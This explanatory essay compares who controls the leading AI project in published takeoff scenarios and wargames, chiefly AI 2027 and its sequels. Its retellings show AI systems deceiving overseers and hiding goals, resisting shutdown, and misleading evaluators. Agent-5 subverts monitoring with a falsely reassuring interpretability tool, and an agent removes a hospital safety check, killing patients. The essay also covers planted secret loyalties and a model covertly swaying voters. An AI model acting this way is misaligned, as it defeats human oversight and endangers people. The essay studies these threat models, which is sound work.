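# Who controls the leading AI project in published takeoff scenarios and wargames

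## Scenario forecasts and the meaning of control

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of how AI development could go, detailed enough that readers can check it against events or argue with it. Many recent forecasts cover takeoff, the period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise much faster than before. Research groups have also run wargames of this period, in which participants play governments and companies and decide what to do as the situation unfolds.

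A takeoff scenario has to put someone in charge of the most advanced AI project. In some, the company that built it stays in control. In others, control passes to a committee of company leaders and officials, to a single state-run project (as in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, 2024), or to several countries that hold each other to shared limits. These works are hard to compare because they have different aims and because "control" covers several powers that different people may hold.

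Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s, and Royal Dutch Shell made it popular in business by weathering the 1973 oil crisis better than most of its sector, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). Scenario planning prepares people for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. Some AI scenarios are written for the same purpose, while others are meant to predict what will happen.

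### Four kinds of work

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a prediction that follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company standing in for whichever firm is ahead. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The year 2027 was their single most likely date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board), but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought that progress from an AI that is a capable research engineer to one better than all humans at every task could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

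The "race" ending of *AI 2027* deserves more weight as a forecast than the "slowdown" ending. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the same branching point and looked for the course most likely to leave humans in control. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland say this ending was harder to write because they were steering towards a good outcome from a difficult start. Who holds power at the end of the slowdown branch therefore reflects what the authors thought a good outcome would take more than what they expected to happen.

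AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled *Plan A*, resembles the team's earlier *AI 2027*, but the team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". It came out in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) covered it on 9 July. Four of its six named authors also wrote *AI 2027*. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act to delay it.

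The label matters because the new scenario stipulates that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country has to behave believably and will try to thwart the Americans when it has reason to. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, explains this rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

Only some of the events in *Plan A* are forecasts. When China accepts joint limits, *Plan A* is claiming that a Chinese government in that position plausibly would, and a critic can dispute this like any other forecast. The scenario also has an American president propose the limits in the first place, but it does not claim that presidents tend to do such things. Private companies still train the models in the scenario's 2030s, but this does not mean that *Plan A* treats a government takeover as unlikely.

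A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement made a related complaint that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies, even though the political motives for doing so are strong. This would be a serious omission if the scenario were a forecast. It matters less because the scenario is a recommendation, but the team also considers its plan plausible enough to aim for, and the plan is less plausible if a takeover is likely to derail it.

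A third method is to set several futures side by side without estimating how likely each one is, as the UK Government Office for Science does with five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office built its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. Staff picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The June 2026 update uses six factors and again has five scenarios. Officials can test a policy against all five, or choose a future they would prefer and work backwards to the steps that lead there (backcasting). Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used a similar method to produce five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

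The experts chose the five British futures for variety, so the number that share an outcome doesn't measure how likely it is. The leading American companies merge into a public–private partnership in only one of the five, Take-Off, but this does not put the odds at one in five. Take-Off also shares a good deal with *AI 2027*, including companies that pay people to record themselves doing tasks and a fear that a small AI lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless". The two works probably agree about government involvement partly because one drew on the other, or both drew on the same ideas.

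Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a shorter type of wargame. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the basic design, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team devises up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then resolves all the teams' choices together. Because the players create the plot, a game can produce moves that no single author would have thought of.

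The rules and the facilitator also shape the outcome. The game is mainly a teaching tool, and its three facilitators had helped design it. They varied somewhat in how they resolved actions such as an attempt to nationalise a company, so whether a government team takes over a firm depends partly on the facilitator's ruling. Facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of what they report rests on memory. However, at least 39 games included some players with expert knowledge of AI, which makes the players' decisions more informative than a random group's.

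### Terms used throughout

The leading project is the organisation that has the most capable AI systems at a given moment, whoever owns it. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a finished system. The weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the system. The Spec is the document that sets out how a developer wants a system to behave and whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI uses that name, while Anthropic calls its version a constitution.

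The research multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, is with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much of this progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but excludes gains from adding compute. In *AI 2027*, those gains make up about half of current progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

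Who leads in a given month matters so much in takeoff stories because of this multiplier. OpenBrain's reaches about 50 in September 2027. At that rate, two months of work equal more than eight years at the human pace, at least until diminishing returns set in, so a rival two months behind may be a long way behind.

### Five questions about control

"Who controls the project?" breaks down into five questions:

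1. Who owns the company and its compute?
2. Who decides whether to train, use or pause a model?
3. Who guards the weights?
4. Whose orders do the AI systems follow?
5. Who can replace the managers?

The answer to the second question determines how to classify an arrangement. If the company's managers make these decisions, the arrangement counts as company control, even when the government is a major customer or receives regular briefings. The answers to the other questions indicate how secure that control is and who could take it away.

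Ownership is the easiest of the five to observe, but it can be misleading because a company may own its models and depend on someone else for the computers. Kokotajlo and Lifland note, for example, that OpenBrain has its share of the world's compute in collaboration with a large cloud provider. Custody of the weights is easy to overlook because it looks like a security matter, but guards who protect a data centre from thieves can also be ordered to keep the staff out.

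The fourth question becomes more pressing as AI systems take over more of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine executives who worry that the president will decree that the AIs be loyal to him personally, and a president who objects that nobody voted for the chief executive who currently commands them. Both sides assume that the systems will obey somebody, which is uncertain. In *AI 2027* the developers can write a Spec and train a model on it, but they cannot check whether the training worked. In the British office's Take-Off scenario the partnership controls access to the most advanced systems while the leading system conceals goals of its own. Once that happens, the answers to the other four questions matter much less.

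In the middle of *AI 2027*, the answers differ. OpenBrain is a private company with a contract from the US Department of Defense. After Chinese agents steal the weights of one of its models, the government adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. The contract then requires everyone who works on the models to have a security clearance, and some employees lose their jobs as a result. The chief executive and his colleagues still decide what to train. In June 2027, for example, the company chooses to keep training its existing system almost continuously rather than start new giant training runs.

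OpenBrain is privately owned, its managers decide about training, company and government staff guard the weights together, the Spec is a company document, and so far nobody in government has tried to remove the managers. Judged only by who guards the weights, this might look like a government project. Judged by the second question, who decides about training, the company still controls it, though officials have gained information and leverage. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland have OpenBrain limit knowledge of an earlier model's full abilities to a small group that includes 200 company researchers and 50 government officials.

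In October 2027 the government amends its contract with OpenBrain to create a joint committee of company and government representatives, which changes the form of control while leaving the company in private hands. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests from employees. That detail is open to doubt, because in the scenario most of OpenBrain's employees could no longer contribute usefully by June, and it is not obvious why such an alarmed government would yield to them in October. It does show why the fifth question needs asking separately, because formal authority to dismiss a manager and the practical ability to do so do not always go together.

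The table answers the second question for the main works. In all the written scenarios, private companies run the leading project when takeoff begins, but the scenarios differ on who ends up controlling it. The last column mixes outcomes that authors expect with one that they want, so it is best read together with the column for kind.

| Work | Date | Authors | Kind | Control at start of takeoff | Control at end |
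|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Prediction | Private companies | National project |
| Intelligence Rising | October 2024 (games 2020–24) | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Wargame | Rival states and companies | Varies; often several winners |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | April 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean, Alexander | Prediction | Company | The AI systems |
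| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2025 | As above | Prediction, steered to a good outcome | Company | Joint committee |
| *AI Scenarios 2030*, Take-Off | June 2026 | Government Office for Science | One of five alternative futures | US companies | Public–private partnership, in name |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo | Recommendation | Companies | Joint US–China regime, then trusted AIs |

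## The company stays in control

A company stays in control if its managers decide what to train, use and pause, even if the government is heavily involved. The government can post guards at the company's data centres, vet its staff and give it security orders without taking over those decisions. *AI 2027* depicts this arrangement in detail. Between January and September 2027, American officials gain more and more ways to watch and constrain OpenBrain, but they never decide what it trains.

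A security condition that slowed training badly enough would amount to a decision about training. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. The simplest robust fix would be to close every high-bandwidth connection out of the data centres. But the data centres that train models have to exchange weights quickly, so OpenBrain keeps those links open and adds monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. The needs of training limit the security measures, even though security is where the government is most involved.

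### OpenBrain from January to September 2027

The government's formal leverage over OpenBrain is a 2026 Department of Defense contract for cyber work, data analysis and research. Kokotajlo and Lifland made it an Other Transaction agreement, though they are "not at all confident" that a real collaboration would take this form. Officials later write security and clearance requirements into the contract, so they don't need a new law.

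In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. The 50 officials who know what the model can do include 15 from the White House and ten each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the government's cybersecurity agency. Only five come from the US AI Safety Institute, whose job is to test such systems.

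OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council and other agencies in February. The company considers this prudent because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it, and officials might find out anyway. The officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. It is a little worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work in parallel. AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities, and someone mentions nationalising the company.

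Other cabinet officials think that is premature. A staffer writes the president a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalisation, and he defers to his advisers, who are tech industry leaders. They argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president only adds some security requirements to the contract. The Chinese theft happens before the new requirements can help, and it brings government personnel onto OpenBrain's security team.

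By May the president has seen an early version of the next model, Agent-3. Some employees sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs under the new clearance rule because of fears that they might become whistleblowers. The rule gives the government some say over who works at OpenBrain, but it also removes some of the people most likely to tell officials things management would rather keep quiet.

In July, OpenBrain's American rivals push for immediate regulation to slow it down. Their newest models are only approaching the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January, and they can see that they are falling behind. They are too late, because OpenBrain already has the president's support. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its internal model that is far better than anything the rivals sell.

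In August the speed of AI research finally alarms the White House. It orders OpenBrain to further restrict its internet connections and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. The government and the company also agree on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where they detect something suspicious.

Officials also draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law that lets the president direct private firms and resources for national defence. Under the plan, the government would take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute would rise from 20% to 50%. Officials do not carry out the plan during these months. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resisted, though the government might be able to win their cooperation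 by bringing them into the project.

The clearest test of who is in charge comes in September, when a handful of OpenBrain executives decide whether to pause the most capable AI in the world. The company's safety team has evidence that this new model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. In a series of tense meetings, the team asks the executives to stop using Agent-4 until they can run more tests. The executives are interested, but they keep the model running because the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

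By September, two of the five questions about control have clearly different answers: who guards the weights and whose orders the AI systems follow. The managers still decide on training and use.

| Question | January 2027 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company and its compute? | Private owners | Private owners, with an unused plan to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres |
| Who decides whether to train, use or pause a model? | OpenBrain's managers | OpenBrain's managers, with a shutdown system for emergencies |
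| Who guards the weights? | Company staff | Company staff, military and intelligence personnel, and Agent-4, which now handles cybersecurity |
| Whose orders do the AI systems follow? | Mostly the company's | Agent-4 does most tasks as instructed but has goals of its own |
| Who can replace the managers? | The board, or the president if he nationalises the company | The same, and nobody has tried |

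### Closer rivals and a slower takeoff

OpenBrain starts with a lead of three to nine months over its competitors. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shortens that lead to one month. Steven wrote it at the start of 2026 as part of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped select the events and broadly agree that they are at least plausible. In this scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph. The other main change is that Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. Steven also makes alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent.

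At first the three companies have as much freedom as OpenBrain has in the original. The White House adds its people to all three security teams. The companies comply and carry on, since any that slowed down would lose to the other two. They also compete for customers and investors, so they release powerful models earlier. One of NeuroMorph's agents removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four intensive-care patients die. The White House then places more federal staff in oversight positions, and Congress passes a bill that requires the companies to hand over their most advanced weights to the Department of Energy for testing.

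The companies can still arrange their own affairs in early October, when NeuroMorph merges into Elaris and its shareholders receive 40% of the new firm. Later that month the president orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4. OpenBrain's managers are then no longer in control, because the president has decided whether a model is used. In November the president uses the DPA to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, and a committee of officials and company leaders takes charge of decisions that matter to national security. Steven calls this nationalisation, but control by a joint committee is a better description because Elaris is still a company and its leaders sit on the committee.

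Company control lasts until October 2027 in both stories, but the match means little because Steven deliberately kept the original timeline. The more interesting difference is who gains from the DPA. In *AI 2027* the government plans to take compute from the trailing companies to benefit OpenBrain. Here it takes compute from OpenBrain to benefit a competitor whose model looks safer, so leading the race protects a company only while the president trusts it more than the alternatives.

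Steven also assumed a more capable government, so closer competition doesn't explain all of this. One reader objected that even this scenario gives the government and the public too much credit. The reader thought four deaths would be in the news for a day, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 to produce the reaction in the story. Kokotajlo said the upheaval felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" to him, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. The committee doesn't keep control either. By the end, the leading AI systems have negotiated a division of the universe's resources, and humanity and its AI get a quarter.

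L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (February 2025) came out two months before *AI 2027* and differs from it in pace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pull away from the other developers, but none of the three gets far enough ahead to dominate. Anthropic, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, keeps its largest model for internal use. By 2028 its systems are superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research, but self-improvement remains slow because the research has to wait for expensive experiments.

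In this story, the US government restricts what leaves the country, but the companies still make the decisions about training. When Anthropic asks the State Department to pass some safety findings on to Chinese developers, the department refuses. The government also tries to limit the spread of tools that prove software correct.

In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, the US government does not nationalise the AI companies. One reader concluded that if the companies still had wide freedom of action and controlled armies of robots, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind must have replaced the US government in all but name. L Rudolf L disagreed, arguing that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power and that there is one government but several competing companies. The reader replied that the American state would lose much of its competence over the next 10 to 15 years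 and react too slowly.

The scenario can't settle this because, as its author L Rudolf L pointed out, it doesn't mention companies in the mid and late 2030s. L Rudolf L's optimism about government also depends heavily on the slow takeoff. Another commenter expected superintelligence less than a year after the point the story reaches in 2027–28. On that schedule, politicians would have to notice the threat and respond within months.

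All of these stories largely treat a company as a single decision-maker. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, considers the possibility that one executive ends up with the power. In *AI 2027*, the 200 company insiders who know what Agent-2 can do include only ten executives. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, expects that if the systems are successfully aligned, power will by default go to a few dozen or so tech leaders and members of the executive branch. He thinks that group would be too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial". That offers some reassurance about company control, but only if the group stays divided.

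### Four reasons to leave the company in charge

In *AI 2027*, the government considers AI its second-highest priority but still lets a private company run the leading project. This outcome rests on four premises: officials learn late, they depend on the company for information, a race with a foreign rival makes interference risky, and the company has the president's support.

The president hears about Agent-2 within weeks, but officials take longer to understand what it means. While AI makes research two or three times faster, they can think of it as the equivalent of good personal assistants. They grasp the situation only in August, when AI systems are plainly doing most of the research. Outside the small group with access, most politicians and civil servants keep underestimating progress, partly because the truth sounds like science fiction.

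This depends on OpenBrain being able to keep its models to itself. Steven argues that a closer race would lead to earlier releases, more public awareness and more scrutiny of the companies. The original story offers some support for this, since OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini as soon as its rivals get near. So officials probably learn late only if one company has a comfortable lead. The reader who thought the public would shrug off the hospital deaths would reply that people can have a powerful AI on their phones and still not recognise its significance. That may be true of voters, but it is less convincing for defence officials, who in *AI 2027* see the military value of Agent-2 at once.

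The president's dependence on the company is clearest in August, when he begins to wonder whether the AI systems are on America's side. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. It is wrong and had no reliable way to check, so by taking its word the president is exposed to the company's ignorance as well as its bias.

But he doesn't have to take its word. By then the government has people inside the project and on the security team, and is listening to the employees' phones. It could demand the weights and test them, as Congress does in the AI Futures Project sequel. The Department of Energy oversees the tests in that story, but AI systems do the actual testing, Agent-4 misleads the evaluators, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. Still, the White House gets an official judgement that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned,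 and that is enough for the president to overrule OpenBrain. This seems a good objection. Officials in *AI 2027* are dependent largely because they haven't built their own way to test the models, and a government that started earlier could be much less so.

The race with China is the most important part of the argument. OpenBrain's leaders cite it as their reason for continuing to use Agent-4, and White House officials believe that they will lose catastrophically if they don't keep developing more capable AI. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* objects that the plot treats worrying about safety and wanting America to win as the same concern, and that every coincidence favours the leading American company. The objection has some merit, because China has an interest in an arms control treaty and its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere", so the race is partly Washington's own choice.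 But the story doesn't make the racers look good, since the AI systems take over from everyone in the race ending.

A more damaging problem is that a race can also be a reason to nationalise. China's government responds to the same competition by merging its companies' efforts into one. If a six-month lead could leave an enemy defenceless, a president might well want the country's chips and researchers in one project that he directs. The advisers argue that a takeover would slow the progress the government wants. They could be right, because in June OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress each month, so even a brief disruption would set it back considerably. But the advisers come from the tech industry and have an obvious interest in saying so, and nothing in the plot tests their claim.

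The race supports a narrower claim, that governments will avoid measures that slow the leader down. It gives them no reason to avoid measures that speed the leader up, such as the August DPA plan, which would more than double OpenBrain's compute. The managers might not keep their independence if they accepted that compute, because the president would have a good deal of leverage over a company that got more than half of its computers through a presidential order.

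The last premise is that the president supports OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided, too deferential to the president and too poorly informed to stop the company, so his support is nearly all it needs. The White House can also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. The failure of the rivals' campaign in July is an example of how this support helps OpenBrain.

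This is probably the weakest of the four premises, because it rests on one person's opinion of a very unpopular company. In July 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. By August the president worries that the AI systems might be flattering him now to betray him later. As L Rudolf L's point about politicians suggests, a president who sees a company becoming more powerful than he is has every reason to withdraw his support. Several large technology companies also lobby for regulation and fail, which is a little too convenient. The only explanation given is that they started too late, and real companies in that position would presumably have started earlier.

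A defender can answer that the support only has to last a few months. In the story it does last that long, but in October a leaked memo about Agent-4 causes a public outcry and the White House increases its control. The four premises are better at explaining why the government hesitates than at showing that it will keep hesitating. But if takeoff is fast enough, a few months of hesitation might cover most of the period that matters.

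### When the staff can no longer follow the work

In June, removing the human researchers would still slow OpenBrain's work by half. By September, the company is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the staff can barely keep up with Agent-4's work. *AI 2027* compares the staff's position to that of OpenBrain's board of directors. They have authority over the AI systems and receive reports, but the AI systems do the work and know the details.

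A board that relies on its executives' reports can still control the company by asking for an audit, rejecting a plan or dismissing the chief executive. OpenBrain's leaders appear to have similar powers in September, since the safety team asks them to halt Agent-4 and presumably believes they can. On that basis, the arrangement still counts as company control.

The comparison is less reassuring for audits. A board can hire accountants as good as the company's own, but OpenBrain's main auditor, Agent-3, is much less intelligent than the system it is checking. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if monitoring gets 1% of the company's compute, and the monitoring system needs a tenth as much compute to run as Agent-4, it can check about a tenth of Agent-4's processing. The managers also get much of their advice from AI. From June onwards, Agent-3 increasingly suggests how to allocate resources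 and handle relations with the government, so some of what officials hear from OpenBrain has been through an AI system first.

The leaders may not have been able to halt Agent-4 if they had tried. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, they shut it down and it doesn't resist. Kokotajlo has since called this a flaw, because he thinks a system like Agent-4 would probably find a way to resist. If he is right, OpenBrain's managers may have lost the ability to pause before anyone asked them to.

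Company control in September 2027 therefore means that OpenBrain's managers have authority over the project, but not necessarily that they direct much of the work. The same would be true of government control if officials replaced those managers at this point. The officials would receive the same reports from the same AI systems and have less experience judging them.

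## A joint committee of company and government

In *AI 2027*, a joint committee takes over the main decisions about OpenBrain in October 2027, after a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* the safety team's memo on Agent-4, a model the public had never heard of. The newspaper reports signs that the model is misaligned, along with test results showing that it could help people make bioweapons and could automate most white-collar jobs.

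The leak causes a massive backlash. Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and members of the alignment team. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

The White House has three worries: the AI may be misaligned, OpenBrain's aims may differ from the country's, and people are losing their jobs. AI now does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, although unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year. The worry about OpenBrain's aims best explains why the government wants a committee, because officials who distrust the company's managers need seats in its management. A president worried only about misalignment could order the company to switch off Agent-4, and one worried only about unemployment could ask Congress for money.

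Under the amended defence contract, several government employees sit with the company's leaders on a new "Oversight Committee". The chief executive keeps his job because of the employee protests. The White House then tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but now has the oversight it needed.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, finds such a committee plausible. He also agrees that employees' loyalty to their companies and chief executives would be a major obstacle to centralisation, which makes the White House's retreat a little easier to believe.

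Harms is less convinced by the backlash. He expects many serious people to dismiss the newspaper story as hyperbole, and he takes the 20% figure to mean that the vast majority still don't take AI seriously. That reading seems too strict. Scores on Gallup's question about the most important problem are hard to raise, as the *AI 2027* team pointed out in a reply to another critic, and climate change had scored 1% the month before, so 20% is a lot. But the team also stood by a prediction that only 4% would name AI in 2027 even once advanced hacking systems existed, so the public anger in the scenario depends heavily on the leak.

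In the scenario Harms finds most plausible, the White House coerces several labs into working together because of reports that China has taken the lead. He expects no American company to be clearly ahead, in which case a committee attached to one company would control only part of the frontier. The *AI 2027* team replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that in a fast takeoff even a small lead in time becomes a big gap in capabilities. The team's sequel partly supports Harms, since its committee appears only after the president has chosen between close rivals.

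### The vote on Agent-4

The committee's first major decision is whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that trusting it further carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives repeat the objections that prevailed in September. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain gives Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

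The two endings of *AI 2027* split at this vote. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, and 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company in the race ending. If two members of the majority changed sides, one ending would become the other. If one did, the vote would be tied, and the scenario includes no rule for breaking a tie.

The authors steered the slowdown branch towards a good result, so the equal margins don't mean that they think the two outcomes are equally likely. The vote does show that the form of control determines little, because the same committee, created by the same contract for the same reasons, can decide either way.

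Adding officials to the company's management doesn't necessarily add a neutral party. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the people making the decision, OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials, stand to lose a lot of power if they slow the research down. The scenario doesn't include each member's vote, so readers can't tell whether the officials changed the outcome. In the scenario, public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment lead to the slowdown. The leak may therefore matter more than the committee, because frightened executives could have made the same decision without the officials.

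A reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 lets the committee's decision take effect, when its cybersecurity work let it see that people had caught it. In an answer that the *AI 2027* team published, Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but less good at corporate politics, and that the committee might decide out of its sight and act before it could react. If Wei Dai is right, the committee can enforce a decision about Agent-4 only if Agent-4 wants the same outcome.

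### The committee in the race ending

After the vote to continue, the committee keeps its formal authority but quickly loses the ability to use it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose overriding goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 has access to the company's emails and internal messages, so it can predict what evidence would make the committee stop the project and prevent that evidence from appearing. For example, it builds a tool for reading a model's internal reasoning that passes every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

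The committee is easy to persuade because it has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind. Its members are thrilled with the new model, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy. When China offers large concessions for a pause, the company's leaders ask the president why anyone would stop while winning, and he agrees with them.

*AI 2027* puts the last plausible chance for humans to control their future in December 2027, about two months after the government sets up its oversight. By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's compute. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the people in charge almost always accept its recommendations. The AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

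### Six American projects become one

In the slowdown ending, the committee first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and because the copies can't agree on a story, their lies contradict each other. This finally convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut the model down, though the authors remark that most people would have needed far less evidence.

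The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up AI research by a factor of about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the change, so the government looks for another way to stay ahead.

In November 2027 the president negotiates with the other American AI companies. Their leaders want to keep some power and are less confident in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is. They agree to cooperate in return for concessions, including places in the project for themselves and much of their staff. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

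As in the August plan, OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has 70%, but the rest of the American compute is scattered among small clusters, needed for critical uses or too hard to secure. OpenBrain had about twice DeepCent's compute earlier in 2027, and after the consolidation it has five times as much. By February 2028 its research multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, so OpenBrain has regained the lead even though it restarted with a weaker model.

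The rival chief executives don't sue, and they accept token payments for their compute instead of holding out for enormous sums. Their places in the project plausibly explain why they give in, but the story leaves out their shareholders. Investors in a large public company would have strong reason to sue, because they would receive very little for some of its most valuable assets and, unlike the chief executive, would get no seat on the committee.

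### Rules for people who don't trust each other

The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the president. Some members are already fantasising about taking over the world. OpenBrain's Spec is vague about whose orders the AI systems should follow, though it seems to put the company's leaders at the top. A few executives and security staff could also give the systems a secret loyalty to that small group, so that the systems only appear to obey everyone.

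The committee's main rule is that all of its members must sign off on any change to the Spec. This stops a chief executive or president from secretly naming himself in the Spec as the person the AI must obey. The members could still name themselves together, without approval from anyone outside the committee. If full sign-off requires every member's consent, each member also has a veto, which would make it hard to correct a mistake in the Spec.

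The revised Spec also ranks orders. Project leaders' orders override those of other people in the project, and orders the committee has formally approved override those of any individual leader. A leader can presumably still give an order alone when the committee hasn't taken a position, which could matter a good deal when the systems do months of work in a day.

Another clause bars the AI systems from helping with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future systems. Without it, a chief executive whom the models had to obey could order them to build successors that were secretly loyal to him. *AI 2027* suggests that this would probably not be illegal. The clause works only if the models follow the Spec. Researchers can check this in Safer-1 and Safer-2 by reading their reasoning, but Safer-3 has a more advanced design whose reasoning people can't read, so researchers have to rely on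 Safer-2 to inspect it.

Finally, all members of the committee, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the models, except for consumers' private data. This is meant to prevent any member from getting superintelligent help in plotting against the others. Members can still plot face to face, and the rule doesn't protect outsiders if most of the committee is part of the plot. Congress and the press can't read the logs unless a member leaks them.

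In the 2028 election, Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the shared logs mean that no member can secretly use it for a favoured candidate. After an argument, the committee gives both major parties the same access. Some members do this on principle, and others because they worry about whistleblowers. The log rule works here partly because the members support different candidates.

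In May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4, its first superintelligent model, with instructions to improve public opinion of AI. Nobody tells the public about the instructions. The vice-president is trailing badly in March but leads by five points by September. The scenario attributes the recovery to a peace deal with China, a slower arms build-up and greater openness, but a superhuman system promoting AI would presumably also help the candidate whose administration oversaw it. The committee's rules don't forbid this use of the model. Giving the candidates equal access doesn't make the election fair if the committee can influence voters directly.

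The five questions about control have different answers at each stage.

| Question | October 2027 | Race ending, mid-2028 | Slowdown ending, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company and its compute? | Private owners | Private owners | Private owners, with most of the rivals' compute added |
| Who decides whether to train, use or pause a model? | The committee, by majority vote | Agent-5, with permission that people almost always give | The committee |
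| Who guards the weights? | Company and government staff, with Agent-4 | Agent-5 in practice, since it has subverted the monitoring | The project, with security meant to stop foreign states |
| Whose orders do the AI systems follow? | The company's on paper, but Agent-4 has its own goals | Nobody's, since Agent-5 works for Agent-4 | The committee's first, then those of individual leaders |
| Who can replace the managers? | The White House in theory, but it has backed down once | The same people on paper, though it would change little | Voters can replace the president, and members could purge each other |

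### Soft nationalisation

*AI 2027* calls the deal with the rival companies "a form of soft nationalization". In soft nationalisation, the government directs private AI companies through contracts, orders and conditions without taking ownership. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024) set out the idea for the research group Convergence Analysis about seven months before *AI 2027* appeared. The post announced a fuller report and gave a preliminary list of 13 sets of policy levers, from monitoring a lab's daily operations to buying its shares.

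Cheng expects the government to use more of these levers as its concerns about national security grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. The government uses several of them in OpenBrain's story, where it sets security requirements, restricts staff and takes a direct part in management through the Oversight Committee. Cheng also lists control over how companies get and use compute.

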